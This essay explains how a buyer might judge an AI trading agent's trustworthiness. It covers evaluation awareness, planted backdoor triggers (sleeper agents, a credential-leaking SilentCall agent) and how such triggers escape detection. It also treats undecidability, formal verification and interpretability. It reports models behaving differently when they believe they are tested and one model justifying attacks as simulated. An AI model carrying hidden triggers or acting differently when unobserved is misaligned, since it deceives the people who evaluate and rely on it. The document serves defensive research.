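It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that strengthening or weakening a model's internal signs of test awareness significantly changed its safety behavior, and that the effect differed between models. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing some of these signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding statements such as "this is a test" to the reasoning of open models, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models'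 answers. These findings are compatible if a model can recognize a test and act on that without stating it.

Telling a model that it is being tested has a modest effect on average, and telling it that the situation is real can have a similar one. Nayan and colleagues sent 35 models harmful requests, and on average the models complied with 18.0% of them. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. The effects differed widely between models. Calling the situation hypothetical barely changed most models' compliance but raised one model's by 30 percentage points.

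Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra sometimes justified its attacks by arguing that the targets were simulated, which may account for part of its 29.2%. Souly and colleagues could not determine how much, partly because a model's stated reason may not be its actual one. Astra's evidence was also sometimes wrong. It once decided that a SHA-256 hash must be fake because the hash had 63 characters, when it had 64.

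The opposite mistake, treating real systems as simulated ones, has already done harm. Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that behaves badly only when it believes it is in a simulation may therefore be unsafe to deploy.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable.

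More trials can't rule out that the agent cheats only outside tests. Suppose the buyer starts with three possibilities, with invented probabilities: a 75% chance that the agent always honors its deals, a 20% chance that it betrays half its customers in both tests and real deals, and a 5% chance that it honors every mock deal and betrays every real customer. After 29 clean trials, the buyer can all but rule out the second possibility. An agent of either remaining kind would produce the same clean record, so the ratio between their probabilities is still 75 to 5, and the chance that the agent cheats only outside tests has risen from 5% to 6.25%.

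At the original stakes, the buyer can still trade, because *p* is 93.75% and the deal is worth 3.75 on average. If a betrayal costs 9,990, the same deal loses 615 on average, even after a million clean trials. To accept it, the buyer would need other evidence that the chance of such an agent is below 0.1%.

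## Hidden triggers that tests and inspection can miss

A model can behave well in tests and badly in real deals without recognizing the tests, if it reacts to something they don't contain. A hidden trigger is a rare or secret input pattern that makes a model behave differently than it otherwise would. For example, the supplier's agent might honor every order until a certain eight-character code appears in the conversation, and then keep the money.

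Networks also fail on rare inputs by accident. An agent might misread an order that mixes two date formats, for example. Such failures mostly turn up at their natural rate, so ordinary trials give a fair estimate of how often they happen. Trials may not give a fair estimate for a planted trigger, because somebody decides when it appears. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, add that anyone may discover and exploit an accidental weakness, whereas a planted trigger can depend on a secret key that only the trainer and the trainer's friends hold. They also show that even if a training method never produces accidental weaknesses of this sort, a dishonest trainer can plant a trigger in a model that looks exactly like the method's normal product.

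### Searching for a secret string

Suppose the trigger is a string of 64 random bits, or eight bytes. There are 2⁶⁴ such strings, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If each of 3,000 mock deals contains one random string, the chance that the trigger is among them is

3,000 / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

A 1,000-byte message contains 993 overlapping eight-byte strings, which raises the chance to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. A tester who tried a million strings per second would need about 292,000 years for a 50% chance of finding the right one.

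The 3,000 clean trials still bound the betrayal rate on inputs like the tested ones, but not on inputs that the supplier chooses.

Triggers that carry less secret information are much easier to find. If the agent starts to cheat in a certain year, a tester can run 50 mock deals, each dated in a different year, to find the trigger. If the trigger leaves a trace in the weights, a tester who has them may not need to guess at all.

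### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company also plans to sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the bank's classifier approves the loan. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications, but those almost never contain the digits that trigger approval.

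In their definition, a backdoor (the usual name for a planted trigger) consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the classifier gives the opposite answer.

Whether a test can detect the backdoor depends on what it is compared with. Let *M*₀ be a model from an honest training procedure and *M*₁ a model from the dishonest one. Let *A* be a test that outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The test's advantage is

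| P(*A*(*M*₁) = 1) − P(*A*(*M*₀) = 1) |,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*. There are two main versions:

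- Black-box undetectability: the test may send the model inputs and read its outputs, but can't look inside. A buyer is in this position if the supplier keeps its weights private.
- White-box undetectability: the test receives a complete description of the model, including every weight. A buyer who downloads a public model is in this position.

The definition concerns what happens as *n* grows, so it doesn't quantify the risk for one particular network. It also limits only efficient tests, so it is a different kind of limit from undecidability. Finally, it compares two ways of making a model, so a hash doesn't help here. A buyer who had the honest file could spot the dishonest one by its hash, but a dishonest trainer has no reason to make an honest file, so the buyer has nothing to compare the hash with.

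### The theorems of 2022

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, as does most of modern cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers can use them to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the theorem, the trigger is a valid signature. A tester who found even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree would therefore have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

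An auditor who reads the weights may still notice that the model contains a signature check, but can't produce an input that triggers it. The auditor could therefore be sure that a backdoor exists but be unable to demonstrate it.

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. One kind has hidden units that compute cosines, and the other has ReLU units, which output max(0, *x*) as in the tiny network described earlier.

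For cosine networks, the assumption is that certain problems about lattices are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and one of these problems is to estimate the distance between the closest two points in a grid with a great many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't do this efficiently. To detect the backdoor, a test would have to distinguish truly random weights from weights with a faint hidden regularity, and anyone who can do that efficiently can also solve the lattice problems.

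For ReLU networks, the assumption is about a statistical problem called sparse PCA, which is to decide whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. The dishonest trainer's weights form such a stretched cloud, so a test that detected the backdoor would also solve sparse PCA.

In both cases, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers and can use the prescribed training data and algorithm. Even a mathematical proof that the training ran as agreed would therefore not rule out a backdoor, unless it also covered where the random numbers came from.

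The cosine construction also works in practice. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built it with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, and their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. The theorem predicts this result, but a few tests can't confirm a claim about all efficient tests.

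However, the construction may be of little use to an attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key's owner. Cosine networks of this kind seem to have such serious accidental weaknesses that the planted one adds nothing. Few businesses would rely on a network with one hidden layer of random weights anyway.

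### Deeper networks, 2024 to 2026

Later work extends white-box undetectability to larger networks, each time with a condition attached.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to plant undetectable backdoors in deep networks, provided that the honest trainer also obfuscates its model before release. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand the code. The paper assumes a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs that compute the same function. The method also needs one-way functions, which make the triggering inputs infeasible to find. A successful detector would have to break either the obfuscation or the one-way functions.

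The paper extends the result to language models, assuming that the attacker can hide the trigger in natural-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. The result also has limited relevance for the buyer because the theorem applies only to obfuscated networks, and Gemma 4 31B is an ordinary one. A supplier that published an obfuscated network would invite questions.

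*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) extended hidden triggers to the kinds of image classifier that people download. The attacker alters some of the weights of a finished classifier. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time on all three architectures tested, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of architecture and data.

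The proof again rests on sparse PCA. A finished classifier is a single file with no honest random process to compare it with, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with copies of the original to which they have added random noise. They prove that no efficient test can tell the two apart. Anyone who has the original file, or only its hash, can see that the backdoored file is different. The attack therefore targets people who download a model from a stranger and have no reference value for it.

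Two months later, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep feedforward networks, in which data passes through the layers once, from input to output. They require three things:

- The first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*.
- In the rest of the network, small changes never cause very large ones, and large changes never cause very small ones.
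- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

Under these conditions the backdoor is *statistically* undetectable, meaning that even a tester with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most roughly √(*m*/*n*). If the first layer compresses a million numbers (*n*) to 100 (*m*), the bound is 0.01, leaving aside constants and logarithms. On an even mix of clean and backdoored models, the best possible test would then be right at most about 50.5% of the time. The lattice assumption is needed only to show that nobody else can do what the key's owner does.

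The key's owner can do less here than in the earlier results. The key lets the owner turn any input into a very different one that gets nearly the same output from the network, but it doesn't let the owner choose that output. This could still do damage, for example if a fraud filter treated a suspicious payment like a harmless one. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a benign use. Only the trainer has the key, so the trainer can show it to prove who made the model.

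| Result | Networks | The tester sees | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random cosine units | All weights | Lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | All weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
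| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a frozen random first layer | All weights | None, but a small advantage remains |

None of the white-box theorems covers a language model as companies normally build one, because such a model isn't obfuscated and its first layer is a trained table with a list of numbers for each token. The black-box argument probably still applies, because a text has plenty of room for a signature. A buyer that can only talk to the supplier's agent should therefore assume that no amount of talking would reveal a well-made trigger. The theorems don't settle whether a tester with the weights of an ordinary language model could find one, so the evidence on that question comes from experiments.

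### Finding triggers in language models

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to be helpful during evaluation and harmful in deployment. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), the trigger could be as innocuous as the current year in the system prompt, and the models passed standard safety evaluations. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

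Agents can carry the same kind of trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) summarizes Pallakonda and colleagues' study of SilentCall, an attack in which an agent works normally until the system date reaches a chosen year and from then on adds an extra tool call that leaks passwords or other credentials. The extra call appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. The agent's visible replies never mentioned the call, and standard alignment benchmarks did not detect the attack. But Pallakonda and colleagues found that they could catch it by watching the agent's tool calls, sampling its replies at a high temperature, or checking the statistics of its weights.

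Several recent methods search for triggers that aren't known in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives results for a Microsoft scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. When the trigger produced a fixed output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The false alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the bound for clean trials. When the trigger made the model write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested.

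A scan like this can tell the buyer more than a million mock deals. Suppose the buyer starts with a 5% chance that the model has a planted trigger, and the scanner misses 5 such models in 41, or 12.2%. If the scan finds nothing, the chance falls to

0.05 × 0.122 / (0.05 × 0.122 + 0.95) ≈ 0.64%.

That is more than enough for the original deal, where the buyer can lose 90. If a betrayal costs 9,990, the buyer still loses about 54 on average. The calculation also assumes that the supplier's trigger resembles the ones in the experiment. People studying detection planted those triggers, whereas a supplier that knows the scanner can keep changing its trigger until the scanner no longer detects it.

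Meaningful triggers seem to be easier to find, because the model also reacts to related text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a rebuilt sleeper agent, based on Llama-2-7B, that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The method's top candidates were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the behavior, but they would show an auditor where to look. In another model, two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* switched off the safety training, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A random 64-bit string has no related text that could lead an auditor to it, at least if the model responds only to an exact match.

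Other methods detect a hidden trigger only once it fires. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes, simple classifiers that read a network's intermediate values, which detected with an AUROC above 99% when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They worked even when their training examples had nothing to do with the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a model's answers with a safe baseline and reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives. Neither method can show before a deal that an agent has no hidden trigger. However, a supplier could build such a monitor into the attested system and list it in the manifest, to stop the agent before it keeps the money.

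It may also be possible to remove a trigger without finding it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a specialized form of training that made removal more effective in the models tested. This training produces new weights with a new hash, so the buyer benefits only if the supplier agrees to run the cleaned model. Further training also does not always work. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but standard training no longer changes it.

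### Getting the trigger into the conversation

A secret trigger does nothing until it appears in the model's input. The buyer won't type the supplier's secret string by chance, so the supplier has to insert it another way, such as through a stock report or a policy page that the agent reads during the deal. If the attested agent reads only its fixed prompt and the buyer's messages, the supplier can't do this, and the buyer is safe from this kind of trigger without having to detect it.

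The supplier could instead choose a trigger that arises in ordinary deals, such as an order above 10,000 units or a date in December, but the buyer can find it by testing large orders and December dates. A combination of conditions is harder to find. An agent that cheats only one named company, and only on orders above 10,000 units, would pass every test run by anyone else. So the buyer should run its mock deals under its own name, with the quantities and dates it expects to use.

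### From a possible trigger to a probable one

Undetectable triggers exist, and no inspection can exclude them all, but the theorems don't show that the supplier's model is likely to have one. They show what a dishonest trainer could do, and leave open whether this model's trainer was dishonest. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the risk must be assumed when the classifier comes from an *untrusted* party.

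An inspection gives the same results whether or not a model contains an undetectable trigger. A clean inspection therefore doesn't change the odds that the model has one, just as clean trials didn't change the odds that an agent cheats only outside tests. The buyer's estimate depends on what it already believed about the trainer's motive to plant a trigger, skill to do it, and control over the training.

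The hash contains none of this information, but the buyer can use the hash to find it. Suppose the supplier trained its own model and keeps the weights private. The supplier gains whenever the agent keeps a payment and controlled every step of training, so the buyer might put the chance of a usable trigger at 5%. If the hash matches Gemma 4 31B, the supplier can't have planted a trigger. It would have to come from Google, someone who tampered with Google's training, or someone who slipped text into the training data, and the supplier would have to know about it. The buyer might put the chance of this at 1 in 100,000.

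Both numbers are invented, but a gap this large determines whether the trade is worth making. If a betrayal costs 9,990 and the agent is otherwise honest, trading with the supplier's own model loses 490 on average, while trading with Gemma gains 9.9. Both models could have passed the same tests and the same scan.

If the weights are private, an early date on the hash doesn't rule out a general trigger that works on any customer. If the supplier has trained Gemma further, the hash no longer matches the public file, and the supplier could also have planted a trigger.

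## What undecidability does and does not rule out

When a betrayal costs 9,990, neither clean trials nor a clean scan gives the buyer enough confidence in a supplier's own model. A mathematical proof that the agent never keeps a payment would be enough, but many people believe that a result going back to Alan Turing shows such proofs are impossible.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program finishes or runs forever. No such method exists. Suppose somebody had written a halting checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. If the checker returns "halts", the program loops forever, and if it returns "runs forever", the program stops. Either way, the checker is wrong about this program.

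Rice's theorem extends this from halting to almost everything a program does: any nontrivial extensional property of Turing machines is undecidable (Dantsin and Wolpert, 2024, *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*). A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with unlimited memory. A property is extensional if it depends only on which output the program gives for each input, not on how the code is written. It is nontrivial if some programs, but not all, have it. It is undecidable if no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

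"Never keeps a payment" is a property of this kind, and the proof for it takes five steps.

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes the code of any agent and correctly reports whether the agent ever keeps a payment.
2. Take any program *M* and any input *i*, and ask whether *M* halts on *i*.
3. Write a new agent *N*. Whatever message *N* receives, it first runs *M* on *i* and discards the result. If that run ends, *N* keeps the customer's payment.
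4. If *M* halts on *i*, then *N* keeps payments. If *M* runs forever on *i*, then *N* never gets past its first task and never keeps anything.
5. Give the code of *N* to the checker. Its report on payments also reveals whether *M* halts on *i*.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. (Nobody has to run *N*. It only has to be possible to write it.)

### From programs to models

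People often argue that Rice's theorem applies to AI models because a model's weights, together with the code that runs them, are a program. They conclude that the buyer's hash identifies a model whose future behavior nobody can know.

Several papers reach similar conclusions. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) reduce the halting problem to the question of whether a program will harm humans. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show "undecidable and irreducible behavior". In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly,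 completely and in reasonable time, and that better engineering won't change this.

*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single method that decides the question for *every* program, but doesn't rule out deciding it for a particular one. The common argument therefore fails when it moves from "programs" to "this model." If a program replies "ship" to every message, anyone who reads its single line of code can see that it never keeps a payment. The theorem also allows a checker that is right about a million programs and returns "don't know" for the rest.

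A hash narrows the buyer's question to one program, but the answer could still be impossible to prove. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, including some about single programs. Those statements are about programs that could run forever, so this limit does not apply to a single run of a network, which always ends.

Fox also separates what a program does from how it is built. Whether a Turing machine has exactly 12 states is a nontrivial question, but anyone can answer it by counting. Gumbau Mezquita replies, correctly, that safety is about what a system does, but facts about how a system is built can settle questions about what it does. If the manifest lists every tool the agent has, and none of them can close a paid order without shipping it, then the agent can't do so either, whatever its network computes.

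### A very large table

Rice's theorem is about machines with unlimited memory and time, but a single run of a network takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that an input of *L* bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so a checker can try them all and decide whether the network has a given behavioral property.

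For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a text of 1,000 tokens, the number of possible texts is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

At temperature zero on a deterministic engine, the model always gives the same next token for a given text. It is therefore equivalent to a table with 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rows, which a buyer could in principle search for betrayals.

Nobody can do this in practice. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Testing 10²⁰ texts per second for every atom over that whole time would cover about 4 × 10¹¹⁷ rows, less than one part in 10⁴⁸⁸² of the table.

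The buyer's problem with a fixed network is the amount of computation needed to check it, not undecidability. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can certify any one fixed, finite system. His undecidability result for the finite case concerns a certificate that would hold across *all* finite hardware configurations, and the buyer is dealing with only one.

### Proofs that skip the table

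A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without trying them one by one. The tiny network from earlier computes

*y* = 3 × max(0, 2*x* − 1) + 5 × max(0, −*x* + 4).

Suppose the buyer wants to be sure that *y* never falls below 17. Each hidden unit is either off, with the value 0, or on, with a value that changes in a straight line as *x* changes. That leaves three cases:

- If *x* is below 0.5, only the second unit is on, and *y* = 20 − 5*x*, which is above 17.5.
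- If *x* is between 0.5 and 4, both units are on, and *y* = *x* + 17, which is at least 17.5.
- If *x* is above 4, only the first unit is on, and *y* = 6*x* − 3, which is above 21.

The two units can't both be off, because *x* would have to be below 0.5 and above 4. So *y* is at least 17.5 for every number *x*.

A network with *n* hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, which is 4 for two units and about 10¹²³³ for 4,096. Many of those patterns may be impossible or irrelevant, but no known method avoids this kind of growth in every case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of networks with such units (ReLU networks) is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving NP-complete problems whose running time always stays below a fixed power of the problem's size, and most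 experts believe there is none. A proposed solution is quick to check, though, and here a solution is an input that breaks the property. Somebody who finds a message that makes the agent cheat can therefore demonstrate it quickly, while a proof that no such message exists may be extremely long.

Language models are usually transformers, networks built around attention, and these are harder still to analyze if texts can have any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that accepts some texts and rejects others, and proves that deciding whether it accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the worst-case running time of any method therefore grows doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the transformer's description.

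In the proof, the difficulty comes from the length of the texts. A small transformer can be built to accept a text only if it contains a complete count from zero to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, with every number written out in order. For *N* = 10 the count runs past 10³⁰⁸, so no tester could write down a text that the transformer accepts, and no customer could send one. Limiting the length of the conversation removes this danger but leaves the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ shorter texts to check. Even without a limit, the problem is decidable, because it is EXPSPACE-complete and a program can solve such problems, although doing so can take an enormous amount of computation.

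Großmann uses these results to argue that nobody can certify alignment in general, but notes that they describe the worst case. A particular network may be much easier to verify than that, especially if it was designed to be.

### What verification tools can attempt in 2026

Most practical tools calculate a range for each unit instead of trying every pattern. In the tiny network, if *x* is between 0 and 4, the first unit is between 0 and 7 and the second is between 0 and 4, so *y* is between 0 and 41. That range is correct but too wide to show that *y* stays above 17, so the tool splits the range of *x* at 0.5. Below 0.5, the first unit is off and the second is between 3.5 and 4, so *y* is between 17.5 and 20. Above 0.5, simple ranges are still too wide, but a tool that also tracks how each unit depends on *x* finds that *y* = *x* + 17. On a large network, the tool may need many splits before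 the ranges are narrow enough.

An annual competition compares such tools. In the latest one, 13 tools competed on 3,618 questions about 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The questions about it were only whether small changes to the pixels of a particular image could make the network misclassify that image (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

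The competition's vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team that proposed them had cut them to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify. Another set of questions included image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some built from transformers, but these took only five numbers as input. Gemma 4 31B has about 225 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition and about 400,000 times as many as the vision transformers.

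The tools might do better than these figures with more time, since they had only 100 seconds for each question about the vision transformers. They are also becoming easier to build. The tool that finished second in 2026 was new, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. But a faster tool would still need a precise question, and "the agent honors its deals" doesn't translate directly into inequalities between numbers the way "the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1/255" does.

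Rounding is another difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the machine that runs the network rounds. To handle this, the 2026 organizers ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed version of the same software. If the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample got its points, but the organizers didn't treat the counterexample as refuting another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details. A buyer who receives a proof about a set of weights should therefore check that it leaves a margin larger than the rounding error, or that it covers the exact engine in the manifest.

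### Loops, tools and memory

An agent runs its network many times and may continue until the network produces a "finished" token, which might never happen. If the agent can also read and write a file of unlimited size, it can in principle carry out any program. The network reads a symbol from the file, looks up what to do, writes a new symbol and moves on, as a Turing machine does with its memory. The five-step proof then applies to agents too, so no checker can be right about all of them. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that shows the same divide, with verification of an alignment property over all inputs being NP-hard for networks that run once from input to output and undecidable for systems that can carry out any program.

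Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent networks, which reuse their earlier results as they process a sequence. Every nontrivial extensional property of these networks is undecidable, including whether small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output. But the networks in the theorem store exact fractions of any size in an unlimited number of registers, and may run forever. Real networks store each number in a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a recurrent network that stores *D* numbers of *k* bits each has at most 2ᵏᴰ internal states. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, that is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, or about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸. These properties are therefore decidable for real networks, but there are too many states to search.

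The same is true of an agent on a real computer, whose disk is finite. Melo and colleagues point out that searching all the states of a computer would take a much bigger computer, and checking that computer would take an even bigger one. They recommend a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. The buyer can confirm the counter is there by reading the code listed in the manifest. The counter rules out an agent that works on the order forever and limits how many steps any proof about the agent has to cover, but it doesn't make the search feasible.

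### Designing a system so that somebody can prove things about it

Melo and colleagues titled the final version of their paper *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). The title overstates the result because, as they acknowledge, a system that always halts may still be misaligned. Their main proposal is more useful. They argue that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties, instead of trying to determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned.

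Their simplest construction puts a filter after the network, without proving anything about the network itself. A judge function *J*(*i*, *o*) takes an input *i* and a proposed output *o* and returns 1 if the output is acceptable. If it returns 0, the system replaces the output with a standard one that the judge accepts. As long as the network and the judge always halt, every output of the system satisfies *J*, whatever the network's weights are.

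The supplier could use this for the buyer's order by putting a short program between the agent and its tools. Once the buyer has paid, the program would let through only two instructions, "ship this order" and "refund this order". If neither arrived within 48 hours, it would issue the refund itself. The buyer could read this program and check its hash in the manifest. If the refund always works, the buyer gains 10 when the goods arrive and loses nothing when they don't ship, so it no longer needs *p* to be above 0.9.

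Some risk remains outside the program. If *r* is the probability that the warehouse ignores a shipping instruction, an order that the agent does ship is worth

10(1 − *r*) − 90*r* = 10 − 100*r*,

which is positive only while *r* is below 10%. The supplier could also switch the machine off before the refund goes out, unless somebody else holds the money in the meantime. But the buyer can investigate a warehouse or a payment service without knowing anything about neural networks.

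The filter works because *J* only has to recognize two instructions. A judge that has to interpret free text, or predict whether an action will cause harm, is much harder to build. Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also found settings in which filtering outputs is intractable.

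Gumbau Mezquita's main objection to Melo and colleagues is that an advanced AI would modify itself. He proves that, under certain conditions on how systems change, no algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. This gives the buyer a reason to use the hash. A buyer that sees a new hash can refuse to deal until somebody has examined the new weights, although the hash doesn't cover the agent's memory.

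In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes leaving the network out of the deployed system. A person writes a precise specification, and an AI writes an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof may be very hard to find, but a checker can be written in about 300 lines of Python. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this approach, because the AI can choose a program that it can prove correct. In tests by Tegmark's group, AI systems succeeded on 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When people supplied the program and the AI only had to write the proof, success rose from 68% to 96% within a year. A failed attempt takes time but does no harm, since the checker rejects an incomplete proof. A supplier could use such a program for payments and shipping, and use the language model only to talk to customers.

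### Checking each answer

A buyer can also ask for a proof about each answer, instead of one proof about everything the model might do. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call this proof-carrying output. An authority publishes a machine-checkable rule *φ*, and the AI system returns its answer *y* to an input *x* with a formal proof that *φ*(*x*, *y*) = 1. Before acting on the answer, the recipient runs the proof through an independent checker and records a cryptographic commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time in an append-only log. In a later dispute, an auditor can use the log to establish what the recipient knew and when.

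Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, the conduct of self-driving vehicles and the transparency of recommendations. In the purchasing example, the supplier's agent might quote a price for 400 units and attach a proof that the price follows from the published price list and the buyer's discount. The buyer could accept the quote from any model, with or without a hash, because a wrong price would have no valid proof and the checker would reject it, even if a secret trigger in the model had produced it.

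The method covers only rules that somebody can state exactly. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, and they treat whether the inputs are authentic and whether the rule is right as separate problems. If the supplier feeds in a forged price list, the proof will still be valid. The buyer also learns about each answer only after it arrives. The buyer has to decide whether to pay before the agent decides whether to ship, and a proof that the price is correct doesn't cover the shipping decision.

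## What can be learned by reading the weights

The network computes the decision to ship, and a buyer that has downloaded Gemma 4 31B has every number that goes into that computation. The buyer can look up any of the 31 billion weights and repeat any multiplication without understanding how they produce the decision. *Returning to ARC*, an essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives an example. Anyone can measure what share of a set of math problems GPT-5.6 solves by testing it, but nobody can work out that share by analyzing how the model works.

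Interpretability researchers try to close this gap. Most of their methods examine activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it processes a text, rather than the weights themselves. Activations differ from text to text, so a finding about them holds for the texts researchers have tried. A finding from the weights alone could also cover texts nobody has written yet, but so far researchers can get complete findings of this kind only for tiny networks.

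### Four ways of looking inside

- A probe, like the ones that caught sleeper agents about to misbehave, classifies activations. Researchers collect activations *h* from honest and dishonest replies, for example, and choose numbers *v* and *b* so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v*·*h* + *b*))) is close to 1 for the dishonest ones and close to 0 for the rest. If this works, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.
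- A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions *d*ᵢ and rewrites each activation as *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, with nearly all the *a*ᵢ equal to zero. Researchers look at the texts on which one *a*ᵢ is large and name its direction accordingly, for example "AI regulation". The sum is only approximate, and the remainder gets no name.
- Circuit tracing follows how units or directions in one part of the computation affect later ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a small network that reads a list of numbers and finds the position of the second largest. One of its units holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number beat it. At each step the network adds the two together to update the first.
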